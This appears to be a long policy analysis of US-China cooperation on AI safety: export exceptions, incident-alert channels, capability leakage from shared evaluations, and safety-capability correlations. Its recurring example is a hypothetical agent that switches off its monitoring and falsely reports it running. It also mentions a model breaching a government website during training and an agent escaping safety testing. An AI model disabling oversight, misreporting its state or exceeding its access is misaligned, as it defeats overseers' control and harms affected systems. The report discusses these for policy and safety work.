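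Other proposals name subjects for exchange but don't specify how it would be legally permitted. ITIF's *China, US Can Compete and Cooperate on AI* (2025) summarizes Daniel Castro's argument for joint research, incident reporting and red-team testing, modeled on US-Soviet work on nuclear safety. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) recommends including Chinese companies in industry talks on tracing the origin of digital content. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy has proposed a channel for incidents. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) discusses how to engage China without spreading technology.

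### The case for refusing

Opponents of an exception can argue that the United States should not trade export controls for safety promises, a principle that many supporters of dialogue with China share. Singer rejects any deal that would give China more chips in return for stronger safety measures. He writes that at the first official talks, in Geneva in 2024, the Americans brought technical experts while the Chinese brought foreign-policy specialists who wanted export controls lifted. Sheehan argues that a government that takes up AI safety as a concession will do it half-heartedly, and that the United States should walk away if Chinese officials offer safety work only on those terms.

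Because a safety exception would loosen export controls, Beijing could bargain over it, offering new testing commitments in return for a broader definition of safety information or for Zhipu's inclusion. If the commitments lapsed, BIS could close the exception, but American labs could not take back what they had already sent. Opponents could also cite recent events to argue that the exception could be misused. White House officials have publicly accused Chinese companies of copying American models by training on their outputs, and even the Center for American Progress would confine its openness to alignment and control research because of China's record of taking foreign intellectual property.

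Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official whom MacCarthy and Schonander quote, wants tighter technology controls to keep the American lead as large as possible. He would also negotiate for some constraints on China's AI development in return for modest ones on American capabilities. From that position, giving safety techniques away looks like a mistake, because making a Chinese model safer also makes it a stronger competitor. For example, a bank is more likely to buy an agent that no longer disables its monitoring.

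A 2025 bill by Senator Josh Hawley would ban exports of AI technology to China and stop American developers from advancing AI capabilities there, according to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026). The tracker showed no progress on the bill after its introduction. If Congress passed such a ban, BIS would probably need new authority from Congress to create an exception.

Refusing to bargain does not rule out an exception, because the United States could adopt one for its own benefit and ask for nothing in return. McGuire himself accepts that tighter controls would not prevent cooperation with China on safety. The objection that an exception would be of little use is harder to answer. If a finding is safe for a Chinese developer to have, an American lab can usually publish it without a license. If the lab withholds the finding because it could help attackers, officials have a good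 reason to keep it from a Chinese company too. Supporters would have to identify information that is dangerous to publish but useful to the developer who can act on it, such as a warning about an unrepaired flaw in a model that Chinese banks already run.

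## What would incident alerts to Chinese developers achieve?

An incident alert gives a developer the chance to find a fault in its own system before the fault does damage. Most of the alert's value comes from its timing. If the American lab plans to publish its work on the monitoring fault in three months, a phone call today gives the developer in Hangzhou three months' more warning. In September 2026 the US and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, but it will connect officials. An alert from one company to another could reach engineers sooner and give them more detail, though labs often have the most reason to withhold the details that would help most.

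### What an alert contains

Neither government has published a form for these alerts. Karson and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, suggest building one from existing schemes, such as the OECD's common framework for reporting AI incidents. The table below lists what a recipient would need to know, using the monitoring fault as the example.

| Field | Entry for the monitoring fault | What a rival could learn |
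|---|---|---|
| What happened | An agent switched off its monitoring software and reported that the software was running | Little |
| Kind of system | An agent for long tasks, trained with a widely used method | That the lab has such a model, perhaps before its release |
| Is it spreading? | No; the lab found the fault in testing and knows of no copies elsewhere | Whether the lab's customers are exposed |
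| Likely cause | Rewards given only for finishing tasks | Part of the lab's training method |
| What to check | Whether the recipient's agent does the same when given certain instructions | How to set off the fault in the lab's own product |
| What to do meanwhile | Run the monitoring on a machine the agent cannot reach | Little |
| Confidence and contact | How often the fault appeared, and whom to call | Little |

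The most sensitive field depends on the incident. If thieves have copied a model's weights, the recipient needs to know where the copies are circulating to block them, but it could use the same information to download them. If an agent has broken into a well-defended network, any honest account reveals that the lab has a model capable of it. In the monitoring case, the instructions that trigger the fault are the sensitive part. A Chinese developer could use them to test its own agent, and an attacker could use them to blind the monitoring at the American lab's customers.

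A lab can leave such details out of its first message. An engineer who learns that agents of this kind may be disabling their monitoring, and that running it on a separate machine is safer, can act the same day. A warning with so little detail probably needs no license, even if it goes to Zhipu. But the engineer still wouldn't know whether her own agent had the fault. To find out, she would have to search for the trigger herself or ask the American lab for it.

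### The September agreement

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the government channel to Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on September 20, 2026. According to *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026), Bessent wanted a way to report AI incidents that could affect national security and argued that the two leading AI powers should be more open with each other.

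Both governments announced an agreement at the end of that week, after Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announces a regular dialogue on "super intelligence" (SI), the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese text, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), contains the same two commitments but calls the technology AI. A separate memorandum will cover crisis communications between the two armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

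The governments have published little about the channel since. A week after the agreement, the headline of Brown's *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (2026) still described the alert system as an American proposal. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent told a New York audience on November 10 that the two sides had agreed to set up a direct line for serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release. China's public summary did not mention testing. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident, or how either government should respond to an alert.

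The two governments had also promised another exchange under the dialogue in November, but it is unclear whether it took place. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. The AI result Bessent announced afterwards was an understanding that humans must be involved in any major military action (Reuters, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), the Chinese state news agency's account, reports that Xi asked for closer coordination on AI security risks and that Trump named super intelligence as an area for cooperation. Neither account mentions a separate session of the dialogue or any progress on the incident channel. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reports a broader agreement, but the other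 two accounts don't support it. The two presidents plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### A design for the government channel

Karson and Koh work at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They wrote their proposal after the Beijing summit in May, before the governments had agreed on a channel, and they call it provisional. The proposal is a useful guide to what the channel could look like because the governments have released no design of their own.

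The proposal would have civilian agencies run the alerts. The State Department would lead on the American side, with technical support from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government body that tests frontier models. In China, the foreign ministry would work with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's main AI regulator. Notices would be voluntary, and neither government would take on any enforceable duty. This fits the position Trump took at Shenzhen, where he opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

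The alerts would have a narrow scope. Karson and Koh define an incident as a sudden event in which a fault, intrusion or misuse leads an AI system to endanger life or property, and which requires an urgent, large-scale response. A gradual decline in a model's performance would not count. Officials would exchange technical facts. They would use other forums for intelligence, wider policy disputes and blame, including any belief that the other government had deliberately caused an incident.

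Part of the case for a new line is that the existing ones have worked badly. Chinese officials did not answer calls on the Beijing-Washington hotline after American aircraft bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after an American and a Chinese military plane collided near Hainan in 2001. China also did not use the Defense Telephone Link, which connects the two militaries, during House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 or the dispute over a Chinese balloon in 2023. Even when relations are good, officials need 48 hours' notice to set up a call on that line.

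All four episodes were confrontations, in which Beijing had reason to show its anger by staying silent. Ignoring a warning that Chinese banks are running faulty agents would mainly hurt China. A written notice also doesn't depend on someone answering the phone. The precedents are more worrying for an incident that looks like an attack or happens during a dispute over Taiwan.

Karson and Koh hope that civilian hosts will be less exposed to politics than military ones. But the older hotline connected political leaders, and it failed too. Karson and Koh's other remedy, using the channel regularly for routine matters, seems more promising, because officials who exchange messages every month will notice when one goes unanswered. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, likewise want the two governments to make a habit of talking before an emergency.

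### What a company could add

Under this design, a warning from an American lab might pass through CAISI, the State Department, the Chinese foreign ministry and the Cyberspace Administration before reaching the developer. Any of those offices could delay it, and staff at most of them would be unable to assess it.

CAISI knows more about testing frontier models than any other part of the US government, but it can't block a release and sees models only because the labs share them voluntarily. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls this an "expertise-authority gap". CAISI's political position is also weak. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new director after four days because he had worked at Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told the center to pause publishing its evaluations. In China, no agency is clearly in charge of judging the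 risks of frontier models.

The first official AI talks, in Geneva in 2024, had a similar problem. The Chinese delegates were foreign-policy specialists who could not fix a model themselves. Singer counts the American delegates as technical experts, but Asia Society regards them as generalists because the National Security Council and the State Department led the delegation.

A phone call between labs would reach people who can act on the alert. An engineer in Hangzhou could ask whether the fault appears in short tasks as well as long ones, get an answer within minutes, and withdraw the agent that evening if the answer worried her. If the developer is on the Entity List, a license is most likely to matter for these follow-up questions, because the answers soon become advice on how to change a model. An exception would therefore help the follow-up conversation more than the alert itself.

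Companies can also warn each other about smaller events. A near miss in a test would not count as an incident under Karson and Koh's definition, because nobody was in danger, but another developer might learn a lot from it.

Some messages do need to come from a government. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche's argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that Washington and Beijing lack shared criteria for reporting incidents and a common understanding of how to respond, so one of them could mistake a malfunction for an attack. If an American agent started breaking into Chinese power companies, its developer could explain the fault, but Beijing would want to hear from Washington that no official had ordered the intrusion. A company also chooses whom to call, and may not know anyone at a small developer with the same problem.

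### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, an Australian government website. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached records about individual patients or clients, according to EconoTimes. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026).

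Suppose OpenAI had alerted other developers as soon as it understood what had happened. It could have told them that a model had entered restricted pages of a live government website during training, with no sign so far of access to personal records. It could also have advised developers whose agents can reach the internet during training to search their logs for similar behavior and restrict the sites those agents can visit. OpenAI would not have had to name the portal or explain how the model got in.

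The operators of the portal needed to know first, and in more detail, because only they could close the gap. After them, the alert would have been useful to any lab, American or Chinese, that trains agents in the same way. A Chinese developer could have checked its logs in a day or two and might have found its own agents doing the same thing. The benefit would have been modest, because the reported harm was small and the incident was public by late September, about three months after the developer would have received the alert.

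OpenAI probably would not have needed a license to send that alert to anyone, including Zhipu. It probably would have needed one to send Zhipu the full logs, or an account of which training rewards had encouraged the behavior. It could probably have sent the same material to DeepSeek without a license if it first removed any working attack code.

This case gives only limited support to an exception. Export rules do not explain why Australia waited until September, since a company almost certainly needs no license to tell an allied government about a gap in that government's own website. OpenAI either did not recognize the problem for months or did not report it promptly, and an exception would not have fixed either failure. The breach would probably have fallen below the threshold for the government channel, because it did not call for a large-scale response. Officials also can't pass on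 what companies have not told them. Karson and Koh accept that domestic incident reporting is underdeveloped in both countries, but would start building the channel anyway because AI risks are growing faster than the reporting systems.

### Bargaining, false alarms and exposed weaknesses

One objection is that China will demand concessions in return for taking part, as Karson and Koh say it has for earlier bilateral mechanisms. They think the best protection is for both governments to be about equally worried, and they see signs of this. The Trump administration tightened its oversight of frontier models after Anthropic's limited release of Mythos. In China, the 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, and Xi has warned of losing control of technology.

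The record since September is mildly encouraging. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the September talks on alerts. The agreement followed within days. The United States tightened its chip rules again just before the Shenzhen meeting, but Xi still asked for closer coordination on AI risks. However, China has also tied the dialogue to the wider relationship, so Beijing could suspend it over an unrelated dispute. On September 28, a foreign ministry spokesman described the dialogue as part of building ties based on respect, fairness and reciprocity, according to *外交部：愿同美方通过人工智能政府间对话等渠道保持沟通* (Wu and Feng, 2026).

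The bargaining objection is weaker against company alerts because BIS could permit them without needing Beijing to agree to anything. Beijing could still discourage Chinese companies from replying.

False alarms are a more practical problem. A lab might misread its own test results, or a Chinese developer might suspect an American competitor of trying to scare it into withdrawing a product. How much this matters depends on what the recipient has to do. Suppose a fault, if real, would cost a developer's customers $10 million, and a reliable check costs $10,000 in staff time. The check is worth running if the alert has more than a one in a thousand chance of being right. If the developer could respond only by withdrawing its agent from every bank, at a cost of $2 million, it should do so only if the chance were above one in five. Developers can tolerate many mistaken alerts if each one comes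 with a cheap test, which also means they don't have to trust the sender.

Unfortunately, the details a developer needs to test for a weakness are often enough to exploit it. For example, other developers had good reason to want a warning about the jailbreak that led to the June controls on Anthropic's models, but a warning detailed enough to let them test for it would also have shown them how to use it. Bessent, who negotiated the channel, said in November that dangerous Chinese models were being used in cyberattacks, and he called the American technological lead the best defense. An official who holds that view will not want American labs to send China instructions for making an American agent misbehave.

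A lab can reduce the danger by sending the bare warning immediately and the test after it has repaired its own product. This works well if the repair takes days, but if it takes months, the recipient has to rely on precautions for most of the time the alert was meant to help. Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow quoted in EconoTimes, suggests starting with nonsensitive technical information. That would include the bare warning and probably the advice to move the monitoring software to another machine, but not the trigger or the method for scoring the agent's response, which together amount to a small evaluation protocol.

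## Do evaluation protocols and alignment findings also help build stronger models?

Many evaluation protocols and alignment findings do help build stronger models, but by very different amounts. A list of warning signs gives a rival almost no help in building models, while a scored test suite can also serve as training material. Capability leakage is the help that shared safety material gives a recipient in building more capable models. No published study appears to have measured it for the kinds of items an American lab might send to China, so estimates have to rely on how the material works, past cases, and statistics about how models score on safety and capability tests.

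### How safety material becomes useful for capability

The tasks and scoring code in the lab's test suite are also what a developer needs for reinforcement learning, in which an agent attempts a task many times and training strengthens behavior that scores well. A Chinese developer could therefore use the suite for training as well as testing. The American lab would have little reason to object if the developer trained its agent not to interfere with the monitoring, but the suite would then no longer show how the agent behaves on tasks it hasn't practiced.

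Tests of dangerous abilities are more worrying. RAND gives the example of a test of how well a model helps with cyberattacks, which a developer could also use to train a model to do so. A developer can also benefit without training on the tasks. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, point out that anyone building a dangerous capability can use a numerical score to track their progress. Hard tests also attract effort because developers like to beat them, which Bucknall and colleagues think could be useful when the test measures safety.

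Testers also need elicitation methods, which draw out a model's full ability. A model that seems harmless when a tester asks one plain question may be dangerous when a determined attacker spends a week on it. But a method that gets better answers for testers usually does the same for customers. The best-known example is the instruction to "think step by step", which Bucknall and colleagues say significantly improved performance on many tasks and now appears in the standing instructions of some reasoning models. They don't estimate how much a newer, unpublished method would help a rival.

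Elicitation details are hard to leave out of an evaluation protocol. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which grew out of a conference of more than 100 researchers and officials, recommends that evaluation reports document the elicitation procedure, the system version, the test environment and the criteria for success. Without those details, a second lab can't tell whether a low score reflects a safe model or weak elicitation. The details that make a protocol reproducible are therefore often the ones that could also help someone build a stronger model.

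Research into a model's inner workings can also help build stronger models, though less predictably. Its main purpose is to give developers evidence that a system is safe enough to use. But according to RAND, discoveries in this field have in a few cases inspired basic design changes that made models more efficient and no safer. Efficiency is especially valuable to Chinese developers because US export controls limit their access to advanced chips.

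A CBRN test can contain weapons knowledge. To find out whether a model can explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous, testers need hard questions and an answer key, and anyone who obtains the key learns the answers. A person could misuse the key without any model, so this is not capability leakage in the strict sense. Export rules already treat much of this material more strictly than other tests. Cyber tests can have the same problem, since a study of how AI might attack American infrastructure may require detailed knowledge of that infrastructure. Bucknall and colleagues cite early demonstrations of secure test environments that keep the questions private. These environments might let a developer learn its model's score without seeing the key.

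### Training on human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard example of a safety technique that improved capability. People rate a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they rate highly. Safety researchers helped develop the method to get AI systems to do what people want. OpenAI used it to make ChatGPT, and it became a normal step in building commercial chatbots.

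*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) suggests that the safety method proved so useful commercially because people prefer competent answers. Many of raters' preferences concern tasks such as completing code, summarizing documents and editing copy, so a model that learns to satisfy them learns to do those tasks well.

RLHF also works for whatever preferences the trainer has. RAND notes that a developer can use it to teach a model Chinese Communist Party ideology as easily as freedom and equality.

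Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits any reasonable definition of an alignment finding, and it is also one of the main methods behind modern chatbots. Researchers published it, so exporters needed no license to share the idea. If one American lab had kept it secret instead, a safety exception would have let the lab send it to a Chinese developer.

The finding about the monitoring fault is less valuable to a competitor. Knowing that certain rewards teach agents to disable their monitoring doesn't make an agent better at accounting or programming, but it does make the agent easier to sell, and some buyers may be military. A commander has little use for an agent that might switch off the software supervising it. RAND expects more controllable AI to be used in more military and other strategically important work. An alignment finding can therefore strengthen a rival without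 raising its model's score on any capability test.

### Which kinds of cooperation leak least

Bucknall and colleagues set out four risks of working with a geopolitical rival on AI safety. The work might advance the most capable models worldwide, including in dangerous ways. It might help the rival more than it helps the country in the lead. It might expose other national secrets, such as how a power grid is defended. And it might give a malicious partner an opening, such as a chance to hide a backdoor in software both sides will use.

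They then consider four areas of joint work against these risks.

| Area | Examples | Main concern | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | Confirming how much computation a training run used, or whether a model learned from a given dataset | Inspectors might learn about a data center's hardware and security | Easier |
| Protocols | Company safety frameworks, a common definition of an AI incident, standards for securing model weights | Governments might bend a standard to favor their own industries | Easier |
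| Infrastructure | Shared testing software, a jointly run computing cluster | General-purpose tools and computing power also serve capability research | Harder |
| Evaluations | Benchmarks, attempts to make a model misbehave, studies of how much a model helps an attacker | Elicitation methods and sensitive test content | Harder |

Verification is rated as low risk because it mostly checks claims that have already been made. Measuring how much computation a company used, for example, does not teach the inspector how to use it. Some verification methods are riskier, because a mathematical analysis of a model might reveal properties that its developer had not noticed. Shared protocols are also rated as low risk because they record what all the parties already know. RAND similarly recommends subjects such as risk management and incident reporting over technical work. Bucknall and colleagues add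 that a less favorable rating is not a reason to avoid an area.

Bucknall and colleagues use "protocol" to mean agreed standards and good practice. An evaluation protocol belongs under evaluations, one of their harder areas. An official who read only their conclusion might wrongly think they had endorsed sending test suites to China.

Some work in the harder areas is safer than the rest. Bucknall and colleagues think that testing the systems that monitor and control an AI model doesn't carry the same risks as testing the model itself. This suggests that sharing work on the monitoring fault may be less risky. An American lab could share a way to check whether monitoring software keeps working when an agent interferes with it, and the recipient would learn more about the software than about how to build a capable agent.

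The framework fits an export exception imperfectly. It was designed for joint projects, where both sides learn something, while an exception would let an American lab send material and perhaps get nothing back, which increases the risk of helping the rival more than oneself. The risk of sabotage largely passes to the recipient, who has to decide whether to run a competitor's code. The framework also assesses risks without trying to measure benefits, and its four areas do not include alignment findings. The paper's discussion of RLHF suggests caution, but the paper also states that a state could share a technique that reliably stops AI systems from copying and improving themselves without permission, if sharing it lowered global risk and revealed no sensitive information.

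*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* is more optimistic. It describes "areas of mutual interest", in which developers lose little by sharing, and compares this to how Boeing and Airbus cooperate on aviation safety. The list includes verification mechanisms and risk-management standards, as Bucknall and colleagues would expect, but also certain risk evaluations. Its first example is the risk threshold, a level of dangerous capability at which a developer should take precautions or stop.

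Contributors to the Singapore document came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance, so people inside competing companies find the idea plausible. But the document is not an independent check on the framework, because it cites Bucknall and colleagues for the idea, and two of Bucknall's co-authors, Yoshua Bengio and Sören Mindermann, helped lead the work on it. It also makes an exception for sensitive intellectual property, and labs would probably put their best elicitation methods and training details in that category.

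### Do better brakes lead to faster driving?

A safety technique might increase danger even if it doesn't make a model more capable. RAND argues that giving Chinese organizations "seatbelts and brakes" could help them drive faster and more dangerously. It gives the example of the permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorization. American policymakers were reluctant to share the locks with Pakistan because they feared that a government more confident of its control would keep its weapons at higher readiness, which could raise the overall risk.

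RAND describes three ways in which the same thing could happen with AI. China might become a stronger competitor. Its armed forces might adopt systems that are slightly safer but still unreliable, and one of those systems might start a crisis. An accident in a system that China would otherwise have held back might do damage beyond China's borders.

Some sources support the idea that safety problems currently hold developers back. The Singapore document calls doubts about reliability and security a leading obstacle to the adoption of AI agents, and says that resolving them would help innovation as much as safety. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) also raises the possibility that spending on safety increases risk by encouraging developers to deploy immature systems sooner.

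But the history of the locks also supports sharing. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs. Bucknall and colleagues attribute this to a shared interest in avoiding accidental escalation, and to the simplicity of the early locks, which Americans could explain without revealing weapons secrets. RAND says that earlier contact between American and Soviet specialists helped, and that a lack of contact hindered sharing with Pakistan and China. So fear of higher readiness was not the only obstacle in Pakistan's case. That fear was also a prediction about Pakistani behavior, which refusing to share the locks could not test.

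*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) uses the Soviet example to argue that every state should want to spread solutions to alignment, because no state gains if a rival loses control of an AI far more capable than people. The argument is convincing for a disaster on that scale but less so for ordinary faults, since an American company might benefit if a faulty AI agent embarrassed a Chinese competitor.

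The brakes argument depends on how much extra deployment a safety repair causes, and where. Suppose a repair cuts serious failures per thousand agents from ten a year to one. The developer would have to deploy ten times as many agents before failures returned to their old level, and one repair is unlikely to cause that much growth. But if the repair led an air-defense command to adopt the agent, and a failure there could do a thousand times as much harm as one at a bank, a few new installations might cancel the benefit.

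It also depends on whether the recipient was already holding a product back. The developer in Hangzhou doesn't know about the monitoring fault, and banks already use its agents. A warning gives it a reason to slow down, and a test might too, if the agent fails it. The argument is stronger against sharing a repair, especially with a developer that is keeping a product off the market because of a known fault. A partial repair would be the worst thing to send, since it could reassure buyers without removing the danger. An American lab that shares a repair should therefore want to share the test as well, even though the test adds some leakage.

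RAND accepts that there is some truth in the reply that China's skilled researchers will find most of these techniques anyway, but thinks that even a few months' lead could matter, particularly if AI progress speeds up. Quick rediscovery would reduce both the safety benefit of sharing and the advantage lost by it. If Chinese researchers would find the cause of the monitoring fault within three months, sending it to them now would make agents safer up to three months sooner but give up a lead of the same length. The case for sharing is stronger when a fault could do a great deal of harm in those months and the finding has little commercial use.

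### How closely safety and capability scores move together

If safety and capability always rose together, an American lab could hardly share one without the other. Researchers have looked for such a link by running many models through safety and capability tests and calculating the correlation between the scores. A correlation of +1 means the scores rise together, 0 means they are unrelated, and -1 means stronger models score as less safe.

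The first large study, by Ren and colleagues, is now mainly of historical interest because its models are old. It combined twelve capability tests into a single score for each of 26 chat models and compared that score with the models' results on safety tests. Capability correlated closely with tests of whether people like a model's answers (0.79 and 0.62), whether a model recognizes ethical considerations (0.82), and whether it avoids common misconceptions (0.81). For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another.

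Tests of model behavior gave very different results. Stronger models scored worse on a test of harmful and power-seeking conduct in text adventure games (-0.50) and were more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear (-0.67). Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of knowledge tend to measure capability, while tests of behavior often don't. They warn against assuming this of any test without checking.

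More recent studies mostly agree that the link depends on the test. The largest, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 for its main analysis. For four of seven safety subjects (ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior), model rankings were more strongly related to capability rankings than to rankings on other tests of the same subject. In some cases the relationship was inverse. The pattern held for models released both before and after October 2024.

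Desai and colleagues also tested whether they could better predict if a model would answer a question correctly by giving it a separate ability score for each of two tests, rather than one score for both. On an accuracy scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, separate scores improved predictions by only 0.012 when one test covered ethics and the other capability, the same as for two capability tests. The researchers therefore had little statistical reason to treat the ethics tests as measuring something distinct from capability.

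By contrast, models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, and for refusals, separate scores improved predictions by 0.062. A technique that simply makes models refuse more probably does little to help build stronger models, because it may leave a developer with a less useful product to sell.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025 and measured capability with two knowledge exams. More capable models completed more customer-service tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but were less likely to avoid blackmail and leaks in fictional office scenarios (-0.44). Capability had almost no relation to whether models resisted jailbreaks (0.08). When the researchers expanded the group to about 40 models, the correlation for avoiding blackmail and leaks weakened to -0.16 and the one for resisting jailbreaks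 rose to 0.34, though chance could explain either change.

Wang and colleagues' results show how small samples can mislead. Scores on two of their safety tests appeared strongly negatively correlated across seven models (-0.64), but the correlation disappeared across 18 (0.02). They ran each model only once per test, and knowledge exams may miss the planning skills that matter most in an agent.

Among models with similar exam results, the study found that the developer's identity accounted for roughly a third of the remaining variation in avoiding blackmail and leaks, and more than half of the variation in resisting jailbreaks. The study can't show why, but one plausible reason is that some companies have safety knowledge or practices that others lack. An exception would be most valuable if it helped companies share that knowledge.

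Two other benchmarks also suggest that safety does not closely track capability. *PropensityBench* (2025), which scores models' tendency toward dangerous behavior in areas such as cybersecurity, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general capability. On *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), where a higher score is safer, DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 scored 0.48 and its non-reasoning V3.2 scored 0.52. R1's extra reasoning ability did not bring a better safety score, though one pair of models is weak evidence.

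*PropensityBench* measured capability with LMArena, a public ranking based on users' votes. Ren and colleagues had used an earlier version of that ranking, Chatbot Arena, to measure alignment. Anyone drafting an exception for "alignment" research should be aware that specialists have used the same ranking to measure both capability and alignment.

These studies compared different models at a single point in time, so they show whether strong models tend to be safe. They did not test whether adopting a safety technique makes a model stronger, so a low correlation does not prove that a technique is harmless to share. A more direct experiment would run capability tests on a model before and after applying the technique. An American lab could do this before sending a finding, which would also supply the capability figure that Sheehan's rule of thumb needs. The experiment would still miss some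 capability leakage, such as a rival's ability to sell the safer model to an army or to reuse the idea in a different design.

### Nine items, from a template to a training recipe

The items below are ordered roughly from least to most leakage. The ratings are judgments based on the mechanisms above, and they assume the material is unpublished and goes to a capable Chinese developer.

| Item | Likely safety value | Likely leakage | Main reason |
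|---|---|---|---|
| Blank template for reporting incidents | Low until both sides use it | Almost none | It contains no facts about any model |
| Definitions of risk thresholds | Moderate | Very low | They describe when to stop, not how to get there |
| Bare warning with temporary precautions | High, while the fault is unknown | Very low | It reveals a fault and little about the lab's methods |
| General finding on what causes the fault | High | Low | It identifies a training mistake to avoid |
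| Full test suite for the fault | High | Moderate | A developer can train on the tasks and scoring code |
| Exact repair, with reward settings | High, if the recipient trains in a similar way | Moderate to high | It reveals training details and makes the agent easier to sell |
| New elicitation methods | Moderate | High | They may improve a model's work on ordinary tasks too |
| CBRN questions with an answer key | Moderate | Severe for weapons, smaller for model-building | People can use the answers directly |
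| Full training recipe | Moderate | Very high | It shows how to build the model |

Among the technical items, general findings probably offer the most safety benefit relative to the capability information they leak. For example, an American lab might report that rewarding agents only for finishing tasks can teach them to disable monitoring. Another developer can then check its own training for this problem and work out a fix. This will take longer than it would with the American lab's reward settings, but the lab keeps those private.

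The test suite is harder to classify because its parts differ in commercial value. The scoring rule for the monitoring fault has little commercial use, although someone could reverse it to reward an agent for escaping supervision. The realistic office tasks are more valuable to a competitor, who can use them to make an agent better at office work in general. A lab could give away less by sending the scoring rule with a few simple tasks and letting the recipient write the rest.

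Elicitation methods have safety value because a developer that tests its model badly may release something dangerous without knowing it. But many good methods are already public, and developers can learn those without help. An exception would make a difference only for unpublished methods, which are also the most likely to improve a rival's products.

The training recipe has some safety value because a developer that used it to copy a well-behaved model might copy the good behavior too. The developer would also learn how the American lab makes its models capable.

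If RAND is right about brakes, the exact fix for a flaw should rank lower than its technical content suggests, because it is the item most likely to persuade a hesitant bank or army to buy. A warning without the fix would keep its rank, since it gives the same customers a reason to wait.

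## Would Chinese developers use the material, and could they reply in kind?

Chinese developers would probably use safety material that makes their products more reliable, but they have less reason to use material that only makes their models harder to misuse. Under the export controls China drafted in October 2026, they could probably send back warnings and general findings, but they might need a license for the details behind them. A US exception that required equal exchange could therefore delay the material that is safest to send.

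### What developers do before release

Chinese models must go through government safety and content reviews before release, according to a Reuters report carried by CTV News. American developers submit models to CAISI only if they choose to. Chinese officials could therefore use a shared evaluation protocol in their existing reviews. If they did, it would reach every developer in the country, including those with no contact with American engineers.

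The rules do not cover changes that people make to a model after its release. This matters because many Chinese developers publish their models' weights. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, told China's main AI forum in July 2026 that such releases are irreversible and that users can more easily remove the models' safeguards. A warning is therefore much more useful before release than after. If the developer in Hangzhou learns of the monitoring fault after publishing its agent's weights, it can repair the next version, but a bank running its own copy keeps the fault until it upgrades.

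Other Chinese rules leave companies a good deal of discretion. In April 2026 ten agencies issued trial measures on the ethics review of AI research. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* traces them to an earlier system in which institutions mainly review themselves. A new article in China's Cybersecurity Law requires the state to strengthen risk prevention and safety supervision but sets no detailed duties for companies, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*. Whether a developer looks for a fault like the one in monitoring therefore probably depends on its own priorities.

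Customers influence those priorities and do not always favor caution. In July 2026 the model-sharing company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a model from Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), to contain a cyberattack by an OpenAI agent that had escaped during safety testing. The safeguards on closed American models were too strict for the task. A developer that wins customers this way has little commercial reason to adopt a technique that makes its model refuse more requests.

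By contrast, developers would probably adopt the repair for the monitoring fault quickly, because banks want agents they can supervise. But that commercial appeal is also why RAND worries that safety techniques strengthen a competitor.

Adoption would also protect some Americans directly, because US companies run Chinese models and are exposed to their faults. Chinese models account for about 60 percent of the text that US companies process through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models. That share can't be assumed to hold for the whole market, since OpenRouter is only one platform.

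### Is the shortage computing power or knowledge?

Industry observers told Reuters that many Chinese labs lack the computing power for extensive safety training and focus on making their models more capable. If so, even excellent alignment guidance from an American lab could have no effect.

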